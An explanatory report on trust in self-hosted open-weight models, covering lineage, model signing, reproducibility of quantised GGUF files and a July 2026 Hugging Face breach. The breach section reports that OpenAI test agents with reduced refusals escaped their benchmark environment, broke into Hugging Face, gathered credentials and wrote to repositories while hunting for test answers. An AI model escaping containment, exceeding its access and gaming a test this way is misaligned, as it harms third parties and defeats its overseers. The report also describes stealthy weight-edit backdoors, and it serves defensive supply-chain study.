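# Trust in self-hosted open-weight AI models: verifying origin, auditing behaviour and the limits of control

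## What an organisation takes on when it owns a copy of a model

A language model is stored as a set of files that consist almost entirely of weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, so customers send text to the developer's machines and get text back. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines, which is called self-hosting. The developer cannot see or access a copy that an organisation hosts itself.

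Open source requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, also asks AI developers to explain what their training data were and how they put them together. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included this information. Some developers do release more. A Swiss public consortium, for example, has published a national model's weights, data and training code together. But anyone who downloads one of the popular models gets the trained weights without a list of the data used to train them.

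Most people get open models from a hub, a website that stores and distributes them. The chief one, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, by the figure in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. One reason for so large a number is that anybody can make a new model out of an old one and upload the result. There are several ways to make such a derivative model:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, say a hospital's discharge letters, and shifts the weights a little.
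- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, for instance by averaging them.
- Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. The price is accuracy, because four bits can distinguish only sixteen levels and each weight has to move to the nearest one.
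- Distillation copies no weights at all. The maker trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, so that behaviour passes between them while the files may have nothing in common.

The chain of models behind a given model is its lineage, and after a few rounds of this it can be long.

### How good open models are, and how many people use them

By September 2026 the best open models were close behind the best closed ones. Mozilla put the top open model three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, and at 60% of its price. It also estimated that open models lag by about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. By Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a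 lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla also cites a current estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated three. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had put the lag at less than a year.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies widely by task, which average scores don't show. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, nearly tied OpenAI's Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal (88.3 against 88.8) but fell well behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on expert knowledge work. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on retrieving several facts from a text of a million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), while Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. That difference would matter to anyone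 working with long patient records. Developers ran most of the head-to-head tests on their own models. Few organisations have the hardware to run the top open model. The best model that Mozilla found for a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best for a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below it.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that Mozilla's data end on 1 September 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra arrived on the gateway of the software company Vercel two days later.

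Data on use comes largely from gateways of this kind, which pass a customer's request to one of many models. On OpenRouter, one such service, open-weight models processed nearly a third of all tokens by late 2025, according to Business Standard (2026), and the share kept rising through June. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among OpenRouter's ten busiest by tokens in August, seven of them from Chinese developers, though this count does not show what share of tokens the eight processed. The open-weight share also rose on Vercel's gateway, where Kitson reports that it reached 56% of tokens in August, up from 13% in April. Open-weight models accounted for only 14% of the spending there.

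Mozilla notes that its OpenRouter figures cover only routed traffic, so they exclude a model running on, say, a hospital's own server. OpenRouter sends each request to a company that hosts the model, which means that even the open-weight traffic is not self-hosted use. Downloads are a closer measure of self-hosting. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026, with China ahead since late July 2025. But a downloaded model may never run, or it may serve ten thousand people. Neither measure shows how many self-hosted copies are in use.

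In Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Shane Downing notes that Mozilla advocates for open models and that its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has reportedly described the work as partly advocacy. Most of the numbers come from other organisations, though, and Mozilla includes several that weaken its case, so any bias is more likely to be in how it chose and framed the numbers than in the measurements.

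### Why organisations want a copy

Hrant Kostanyan makes the general case for ownership in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). He is AI governance lead at Reflection, which develops open-weight models, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He compares closed models to renting and open ones to owning. Three of his arguments, on privacy, continuity and independent testing, apply to individual organisations.

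The simplest argument is privacy. If an organisation runs the model on its own hardware, sensitive data never has to leave the organisation. Open weights alone do not provide this benefit. A hospital that sends its notes to a company hosting DeepSeek is sharing them with an outside firm, as it would be if it sent them to OpenAI.

Supporters of open models have a recent example of how owning a copy can protect continuity of service. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users the order covered, so it had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next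 day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). A business that had built on Fable 5 had to use something else for nineteen days, whereas a model whose weights were on its own disk would have kept working.

That is an advantage, but Europa Press' *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) goes too far when it describes a self-hosted model as always available. Servers fail, and an organisation that owns its servers has to repair them. Anthropic's other models also stayed up throughout, so customers who could fall back on one of them mainly lost quality rather than service.

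Kostanyan overstates the case in writing that closed laboratories ask the public to take their safety claims on faith. By Anthropic's account, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined its own staff before Fable 5's launch in thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should make a model refuse harmful tasks. But those outsiders worked by arrangement with the developer. Anyone with the skills can test an open-weight model without such an arrangement, and the tests can go deeper. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that auditors with the weights can modify a model and see what happens, which they cannot judge if they can only send inputs and read outputs. A given hospital may not employ anyone able to do this.

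Kostanyan also argues from market concentration. He cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' production use of language models through APIs, the interfaces by which software calls a hosted model. The estimate is also a useful check on the router statistics, because it suggests that OpenRouter's customers are not typical of large American firms.

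### One model on its way to a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to run a model on a server in its basement to summarise patient notes. Each step in this example is ordinary.

Until a developer uploads a model's weights to Hugging Face, the developer alone decides the training data, the weights and the safeguards. After the upload, the developer can still replace the files with a new version, but so could anyone who stole the developer's account credentials or broke into Hugging Face's machines.

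A third party, perhaps a small firm or a single enthusiast, now downloads the model, quantises it to fit cheaper hardware and uploads the result from a different account. This third party has more freedom than anyone else in the chain except the developer. Quantisation re-encodes the weights throughout, so the hash of the new file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) will not match the original's, even if the quantiser was honest. If the quantiser had first fine-tuned the model for an hour on data of their own choosing, the hospital would still see a file with the same name and size. The developer's cryptographic signature on the original files, if there was one, would not cover the new file.

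The hospital's IT department downloads the quantised version. It chooses the software that runs the model, writes the standing instructions that precede every request, and may fine-tune the model on the hospital's own letters. Any of these choices can change the model's behaviour, deliberately or by accident, and so can anyone with administrator rights on the server.

Nobody upstream can now change the hospital's copy. It will go on summarising notes as before even if the quantiser deletes the upload, Hugging Face closes the account or the developer publishes a corrected version. The developer may never learn that the hospital has it.

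### What the provider of a hosted model would have done

If the hospital had rented a closed model, one company would have handled most of this. According to researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, such a company can put content filters around the model and, because it controls every point of access, enforce rules on use. It can also change the model for everybody at once, or switch it off. The owner of a copy takes on some of these jobs, but nobody can do the others, because they depended on the model running in only one place.

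| Job | Provider of a hosted model | Owner of a copy | What nobody can do for all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Chooses which version customers get and when to retire it | Keeps the files unchanged and records exactly which ones they are | Hold every copy to the same version |
| Control use | Opens and closes accounts, enforces a usage policy | Decides which staff may use the model and for what | Enforce one policy everywhere |
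| Monitor misuse | Filters requests and watches traffic across all customers | Installs filters, keeps logs, sees only its own traffic | See how people use the model elsewhere |
| Patch faults | Corrects the model once, for everyone | Learns of the fault, finds or makes a corrected version, tests and installs it | Deliver a correction to every copy |
| Withdraw | Switches the model off | Switches off its own copy | Recall the model |

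Keeping the version fixed is the only job that ownership makes easier. A provider may retire a model that a hospital depends on, but a copy on the hospital's own disk stays the same. This is a hazard when the model has a fault, because the fault stays too and the hospital receives no notice of it. Monitoring is also harder, because the hospital has only its own logs, whereas a provider with thousands of customers can recognise an attack on one of them from an earlier attack on another.

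The last line of the table is the chief objection to open weights in general. CFG's *Beyond the binary* holds that advanced open-weight models cannot be contained after release, and that others can fine-tune them to get round the built-in safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers agree that a release cannot be rolled back, but they say the developer can still slow the spread by stopping further downloads, and can make the old model obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. Kostanyan also accepts that a release cannot be recalled, but argues that it should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much new capability for harm it adds to what people could already obtain.

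That is a sensible test for a developer or a government deciding on a release, but it does little for the hospital. The hospital's worry is that its copy may have a defect somebody else has already discovered, and nobody issues recall notices for weights as they do for faulty infusion pumps.

### Three questions for an owner

The owner therefore needs some way to replace what the provider did. The trust layer is the set of checks, records and responsible parties that lets a model's user find out where the model came from, how it behaves and who can require a change. The customer of a hosted model can ask one company about all three, though the answers vary in quality. The hospital has to ask different people, and it can infer little from one answer about the others. A model can come unaltered from a reputable developer and still give dangerous advice about doses. The hospital may also have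 to guess at a model's lineage even after the model has passed every test the hospital thinks of.

For an open-weight model, the hardest question to answer is who can require a change. The hospital's management can require one within the hospital, and a regulator may be able to compel the management. That authority does not extend to the next hospital with the same file, which has to discover the fault itself or hear about it. One letter to one company was enough to end every customer's access to Fable 5. To stop the use of an open-weight model, by contrast, someone would have to find all the owners and send an order to each of them separately.

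## Signed models and the quantised files people run

An organisation that wants to know where its model came from can start with a digital signature, which ties a set of files to a publisher. Software companies have long signed their programs. A common format for signing models arrived in June 2025 from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works, which comes down to four steps:

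1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. A large model comes as many files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.
2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a single document, the manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
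4. The user downloads the model and the signature, checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest.

If one bit of one file has changed, its hash no longer matches and the check fails.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, argues for signing a single manifest instead of each file separately. With separate signatures, the user would have to collect and check dozens of them, and files from different versions could get mixed up. The paper also recommends checking twice, after the download and again just before loading the model into memory, because somebody could alter the files on the user's own disk.

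The private key is the weak point, since anyone who steals it can sign whatever they like. Sigstore, a set of free signing tools, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to that account and records the signing in a public log whose entries cannot be deleted. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore for models partly because anyone can search this log for signatures on malicious files. The log only helps if somebody reads it, and PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the signing software's installation page, advises publishers to watch it for signatures they did not make.

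IBM signs its Granite models this way, though it still labels the feature experimental. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* includes a particular IBM email address and IBM's login server. Without those details, a valid signature would show only that somebody had signed the files.

NVIDIA uses a conventional certificate instead. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes on its own hub, the NGC Catalog, since March 2025. A user runs three commands to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and a fourth to check the model against them.

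These publishers may be unusual. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found that 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) contained signed commits, which are signed records of who made a change. That count predates the OpenSSF format and covers an older kind of signature, so it is a poor guide to the share today.

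### What a signature proves

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses the example of Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta trained and NVIDIA signed. A successful check proves that NVIDIA published these files and that they have not changed since it signed them, but not that they match what Meta released. They may differ from Meta's release, because the version in the example is tagged "tool-calling-fix".

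The check also doesn't cover anything that happened before the signing. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both points. Even the earlier signature is unreliable if the training infrastructure was compromised, and Google's guarantee to users assumes that it wasn't.

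A publisher can sign more than a list of hashes. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (these are the files), provenance (this process made the model from these inputs) and properties (the model reached this score on this test). Each claim is made "as attested by" somebody. The signature shows who made the claim and prevents others from altering it without detection, but a publisher can still sign a false claim. If the user finds out, the remedy is to stop trusting that publisher.

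CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers immune to negligence claims if something fails, because a valid signature on a dangerous model is good evidence of who released it.

### Why the signature stops short of the quantised file

Many people who run models on their own machines never load the files that the developer signed. They run a quantised version, often in GGUF, the file format of a widely used program called llama.cpp. Somebody other than the developer has usually made it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could check such a file against the original by repeating the quantisation and getting the same bytes. They write the quantised file Q as the output of a transformation T:

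Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the full-precision weights that go into the quantiser. For GGUF this is usually a 16-bit file that the quantiser has converted from the developer's release.
- θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor (a block of weights within the model). In a file labelled Q4_K_M most tensors have about four bits per weight, but some may have more.
- C is the calibration data. The quantiser runs the model on sample text and records which weights matter most to its output, so that the rounding can favour them. llama.cpp stores the result as an "importance matrix".
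- M is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and the template that lays out a conversation for the model.
- E is the build environment: the version of llama.cpp, the compiler that turned it into a working program, the type of processor and the compiler's settings for arithmetic.

The developer's signature covers at most the weights that enter this process, and a user needs all five inputs to predict what comes out.

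The formula includes E because rounding differences can make the same quantising program produce different files on different machines. When Liu and Tsai ran the program ten times on the same machine, they got the same file each time. llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that lets a few levels represent each block with the least error. Some builds carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation and round once, while others round after each. To three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one the program picks, and therefore the numbers stored for that block.

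Liu and Tsai quantised a model with 1.5 billion weights on an Apple computer with an arm64 processor and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor, the type in most servers. In three of the four formats they tried, the two machines produced different files. A compiler setting that stops the program from fusing the two operations made the files match in all four formats. With the setting on, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the measurement error. A proposal to make this setting llama.cpp's default was still open in September 2026.

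### None of 198 popular files came with enough information

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each, they read only the header of one representative file and checked whether an outsider could obtain the weights, the calibration data, the version of the quantising software and the build environment. They also searched all 198 model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their uploads.

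None of the 198 passed. The weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them, or for 111 if the repository had to supply a full-precision file. But no header recorded a build environment. Nineteen model cards gave the llama.cpp version, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the setting for fused arithmetic.

The headers were bound to fail, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. For 44 of the files, Liu and Tsai also have not shown that the environment matters, because these files use formats that lack the usual search for a scale or formats that Liu and Tsai did not test. So the zero reflects how little publishers disclose and does not show that the files are impossible to reproduce.

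Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce quantised files from four repositories published by bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. All four repositories held models from the Qwen family, and Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only what the cards disclosed, they matched one of the eight files. When they added two settings that the cards left out, the precision of each tensor and the treatment of fused arithmetic, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on x86 and five matched on arm64.

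On x86, whether the files matched depended on the recipe, because those builds did not fuse the operations anyway. The label "Q4_K_M" suggested llama.cpp's standard mix of precisions, but the publisher had used a different one. None of the 23 quantised versions of the smallest model matched when Liu and Tsai relied on the label alone, but all 23 did once they copied the list of precisions from the published file's header. Similarly, for an IBM Granite model quantised by bartowski, 263 of the 363 tensors matched using the card, and all 363 matched using the recipe.

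The eighth file never matched. It was produced by an older version of llama.cpp, which is optimised for the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none reproduced more than about half of the file's tensors. The file may stay unverifiable unless the publisher remembers which machine compiled llama.cpp.

Liu and Tsai had used the publisher's own importance matrix. When they recomputed it from the same calibration text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, but quantising with the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself, not just a link to the text.

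This evidence comes from one unusually open publisher and a handful of small models, so it is weak evidence of how many of the 198 files a determined outsider could rebuild. But it does show that the missing information can be short, since for recent files it is a version number, a compiler setting and a few hundred labels.

### Could the quantiser just sign the file?

One shortcut is for the third party who made the quantised file to sign it. The hospital could then check that the file came from the account it meant to trust and that nobody had altered it on the way.

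A dishonest quantiser can plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, and give the resulting file a valid signature. That signature links the file to the quantiser, and the developer's signature links the original weights to the developer, but nothing links the two files to each other. Liu and Tsai conclude that somebody has to redo the quantisation from the developer's weights and compare hashes. Rounding matters so much to them because if two honest people can get different files from the same inputs, there is no single correct hash to compare against.

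The objection is stronger when the developer also quantises the model. IBM, for instance, uses an automated process to convert and quantise its own Granite models, as IBM's *gguf* describes. Users of those files already have to trust IBM for the weights, so if IBM signed the quantised version, they would not have to trust anyone else. The signature would still not reveal a mistake or a break-in at IBM between producing the original weights and signing the quantised version.

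### Why a close match is not enough

A verifier who cannot reproduce a file exactly might accept one that is nearly the same. To test how safe that would be, Liu and Tsai compared the changes caused by ordinary differences between machines with the changes a cheat would make.

Honest variation and tampering look quite different on average. In a 4-bit version of the 1.5-billion-weight model, honest variation changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations (of the weights in the same tensor). Someone tampering with a stored 4-bit value has to move it by at least one level, which typically shifts the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, some twenty times as far. A checker can therefore count the weights that have moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations and raise an alarm if there are too many.

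It is hard to decide how many differences should raise an alarm. Even without tampering, some pairs of machines produce files that differ much more than others, and a verifier who doesn't know which machine made the file has to allow for the worst pair. In Liu and Tsai's data, this meant about two million small edits could be scattered over the model without raising an alarm. If the verifier knew the pair of environments, that number fell to about 200,000.

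An attacker who chooses the edits carefully needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai altered only the weights that represent a single word, keeping every change under the threshold, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and none of their statistical tests detected it. Changing one word is a modest attack, but a single wrong word could matter in a summary of a patient's notes.

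Exact re-derivation detects any edit, whatever its size or placement, because every edit changes the hash. But honest rebuilds must also match bit for bit, so somebody must either specify the arithmetic exactly or record the build environment.

### Checking a sample

To save effort, a verifier may want to rebuild only a random sample of a large file. Suppose a dishonest quantiser has altered 0.1% of the file's superblocks, which are groups of 256 weights that llama.cpp stores together. Checking one random superblock misses the tampering with probability 0.999. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss it is about 0.999^3000, or 5%, so they have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered superblock.

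If m of N units are bad, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires at most (N/m) × ln 20 random checks, or about 3N/m. This limit depends only on the share of units altered, so a larger model needs no more checks if that share stays the same. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks, and 3,000 checks would cover about 0.01% of them.

The number of checks needed grows quickly as the tampering gets sparser. If the cheat has altered only 100 of the 27 million units, the verifier needs about 810,000 checks. If the cheat has altered only one, the verifier has to rebuild 95% of the file. A sample would tend to miss the edit that produced "hot", because it was confined to one word's weights. Sampling doesn't save much downloading either. To confirm that the original weights behind each sampled unit are genuine, the verifier has to check them against the developer's hash,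 and checking an ordinary hash requires downloading the whole file, about 14 gigabytes in this case. Liu and Tsai prefer a full rebuild when possible.

### A faithful copy of a bad model

Even a perfect rebuild only shows that whoever quantised the model followed the stated process. If the model was malicious before quantisation, an honestly quantised copy will be malicious too, and the hashes will still match. Researchers have also built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only once quantised, so testing the original would not necessarily reveal the problem. Similarly, a record of which importance matrix was used does not show that the matrix, or the calibration data behind it, was harmless.

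### How Debian got there

Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, has worked on the same problem for more than a decade. Its source code is public, but most users install programs that somebody else has compiled, and they can't directly tell whether those programs match the source. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, instructions and build environment can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reports that independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of packages for x86 machines in the version of Debian now in preparation. Users can also run a short command to count the packages on their own computer that nobody has reproduced.

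In May 2026 Debian's software began blocking packages from moving towards a release if they were new and nobody could reproduce them, or if they were existing packages that had stopped being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers said in a later message that maintainers could request exceptions.

Quantised models could also be made reproducible, as Debian packages can, but it would be harder in some respects. Many of Debian's mismatches come from timestamps and folder names, which a build tool can strip out without affecting the program. In GGUF files, the mismatches are in the weights. Debian also records each package's build environment in a small file, which GGUF publishers don't usually do.

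A Debian rebuild also starts from source code, which a programmer can read, whereas a GGUF rebuild starts from trained weights. Outsiders usually can't repeat the training, because developers seldom release the data. Levsen warns that insecure software remains insecure when its build is reproducible. The warning applies even more to a model, because a reviewer can't read weights for flaws the way they can read source code.

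Levsen calls full reproducibility a political decision rather than a technical one, and Debian has a release team with the power to require it. No equivalent team can require it of GGUF publishers, though Hugging Face comes closest. CoSAI suggests that hubs could check signatures on upload and reject files that fail, and a hub could presumably ask for build records as well.

### What the record would have to contain

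Liu and Tsai propose that the quantiser, as well as the developer, should sign a manifest of everything that went into the file. The manifest would need an entry for each term in their formula.

| Input | What the manifest must record | Where a verifier can find it now |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (W) | Hash of the full-precision file that went into the quantiser | The file itself is often public |
| Recipe (θ) | Precision of every tensor | In the GGUF header, but not in the card's label |
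| Calibration data (C) | Hash of the exact importance matrix, with the matrix available to download | Some publishers supply it |
| Other components (M) | Tokenizer, conversation template and metadata | Inside the GGUF file |
| Environment (E) | llama.cpp version, compiler, processor type, setting for fused arithmetic | The version on 19 of 198 cards, the rest almost nowhere |

Such a record could naturally go in a bill of materials, a standard list of the components in a piece of software. Levsen likens Debian's records of its build environments to one. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now also describe models and datasets. But Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, objects that they document what a model was derived from without any cryptographic way to check it. Liu and Tsai also found that CycloneDX does not require the calibration data or the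 build settings to be listed.

Sharif's own proposal, an individual draft for an internet standard, comes closer. It would have the quantiser sign the hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the quantising program, along with the rounding error in each layer. It too lacks the calibration data and the build settings. The program's hash identifies the program but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one on another type of machine. Limits on rounding error would probably let through an edit as small as the one that produced "hot".

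Exact rebuilding may not be possible for some other quantisation methods, which run on graphics processors. For these, Liu and Tsai would fall back on hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which software it is running.

The hospital would gain little by rebuilding the file alone. To check the third party's version, it would have to download the developer's full-precision weights and quantise them, and it could then run its own result instead. For an organisation with the disk space and somebody who can use llama.cpp, that is probably the better choice today, and it leaves one fewer party to trust. Rebuilding is worthwhile when one person's work serves many users. Liu and Tsai therefore want independent rebuilders to publish signed results in a public log, so that a hospital could look up its file's hash instead of repeating the work. Debian already has several such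 rebuilders, and Levsen, who works on the main one, asks for more so that users need not put all their trust in him.

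## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Anyone who downloads a model without checking a signature or rebuilding the file is relying on Hugging Face. They type a name such as "zai-org/GLM-5.2" into a program and accept whatever files the servers send back. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, so everyone who had downloaded a model that week had reason to ask whether their files were the ones the publisher had uploaded.

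### What the hub does for its users

A model's name consists of the publisher's account name followed by the name of the model. No two accounts can hold the same name at once (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*), but the name doesn't prove who the publisher is. In May 2025 Kastner concluded that nobody had linked the name "debian" to the Debian project's internet domain (Kastner, 2025, *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*). He contacted Hugging Face and set up a temporary organisation, which people with a debian.org address would join automatically, as a first step towards claiming the name.

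Each model sits in a repository, a folder with a record of every change, so users can ask for one exact version. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* specifies that only the owner can change a personal repository. In practice, anyone with the owner's access token, a string of characters that lets a program log in, can change it too. Waldman reported at TechTarget that the firm Lasso Security had found more than 1,600 of these tokens left in public places, putting 723 organisations at risk, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

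The hub also displays the publisher's model card, which may not state a licence. Hugging Face can take material down and lock accounts. Its content policy gives an address for contesting a decision. It has restored some locked accounts, according to *Need Help*, a thread on its user forum.

### Why a safe file can hold an unsafe model

Many older model files use pickle, a format from the programming language Python that stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. Those instructions can include commands that run when somebody loads the file, so a malicious file could take over a hospital's server before anyone used the model. Hugging Face scans uploads for such code, but scanning does not guarantee that a file is safe. Holmes reported in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw* that researchers at the security firm Wiz had uploaded a language model containing malicious code.

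The safetensors format removes the problem because its files contain nothing to execute. Each file lists the tensors' names, shapes and positions, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loading program copies into memory. Hive Security, a security blog, advises treating any model without a safetensors version with extra suspicion. The software used with these files can still be faulty. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found serious flaws in model software from NVIDIA and Salesforce, and both companies have issued fixes.

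None of this affects what the model does once it is running. If somebody fine-tuned a clinical model to halve a drug dose whenever a note mentioned a particular ward, only its weights would change. The result would still be a valid safetensors file with no code in it, so a scanner for malicious code would find nothing.

### Who broke in, and how far they got

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, but the company did not know whose system it was or which model powered it.

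Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had reduced their refusals for these tests. The agents escaped the test environment and looked for the answers on Hugging Face. According to both OpenAI's later technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal research model never intended for release carried out most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, and the on-call responders had advised that there was no need to stop it.

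The two companies did not realise at first that they were investigating the same incident. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its own agents had stored. It contacted Hugging Face again and learned that two of them had already been replaced. Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

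According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets, took full control of at least one production server and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*.

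### Whether anybody altered a model

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face was more confident about its own software than about its users' models. It described the packages and container images it publishes as "verified clean". It said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that run on the hub). It did not mention comparing stored model files with hashes from before the breach.

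Hugging Face's later timeline is more definite. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. The company based this on about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which it reconstructed from the agents' logs and matched against its own. These are only the actions it could recover, and it deciphered most but not all of the encrypted material.

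Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that someone may have had write access even if no unauthorised package went out. OpenAI's report confirms that agents had such access. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. Agents also edited one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and proposed merging the change, though it never reached production. They stored encrypted copies of private data in public dataset repositories. Since the agents added material to the hub, Hugging Face presumably means that nobody tampered with its customers' existing content.

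The intruders still probably did not alter a public model, because they wanted the answers to a test and poisoning a model would not have helped. That is a reason to trust the files after this breach only. An intruder with similar access and different aims might well have targeted a popular model.

### What a downloader could check

A hospital that downloaded a model on 12 July, during the intrusion, can run the check from the previous section if it has the developer's signature. It has to learn whose signature to expect from somewhere other than the hub, such as the developer's own website, because an intruder who could replace the weights might also be able to replace the signature beside them. A pass would mean that no intruder had altered the files. The hospital should also confirm the version number, because someone could have substituted an older release that has a known fault but still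 carries a valid signature.

An earlier hash is nearly as useful. If the hospital, or a colleague elsewhere, downloaded the same version in June and recorded its hash, a match shows that the file has not changed since, but not that the June file was sound. This works for a quantised file that nobody has signed. OpenAI found that its agents had also used exposed Hugging Face tokens on 13 and 26 May. It has no evidence connecting the 26 May episode to the July breach, but a cautious hospital would prefer a hash from before May. A mismatch would not prove tampering, because the developer may have issued a correction, and it could confirm whether it had.

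If the hospital has neither a signature nor an earlier hash, it can compare its copy with the one now on the hub. This would reveal a file swapped on 12 July only if Hugging Face had since restored the original, because a bad file still on the hub would match the hospital's copy. It is therefore better to compare against a copy that someone else downloaded before the intrusion, or a hash that the developer sends directly. For a model first uploaded that week, the developer may be the only one with an independent copy. Testing the model's behaviour would catch a crude substitution but could easily miss a backdoor. A hospital that can't do any of this has to rely on Hugging Face's word, which is probably good in this case.

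The hospital has to record the hash of every file it downloads before it needs the hashes, which takes one line of text per file.

### The logs that hosted models would not read

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first submitted them to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which kept the logs and the credentials in them within the company. Hugging Face reports that the team used the model to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days.

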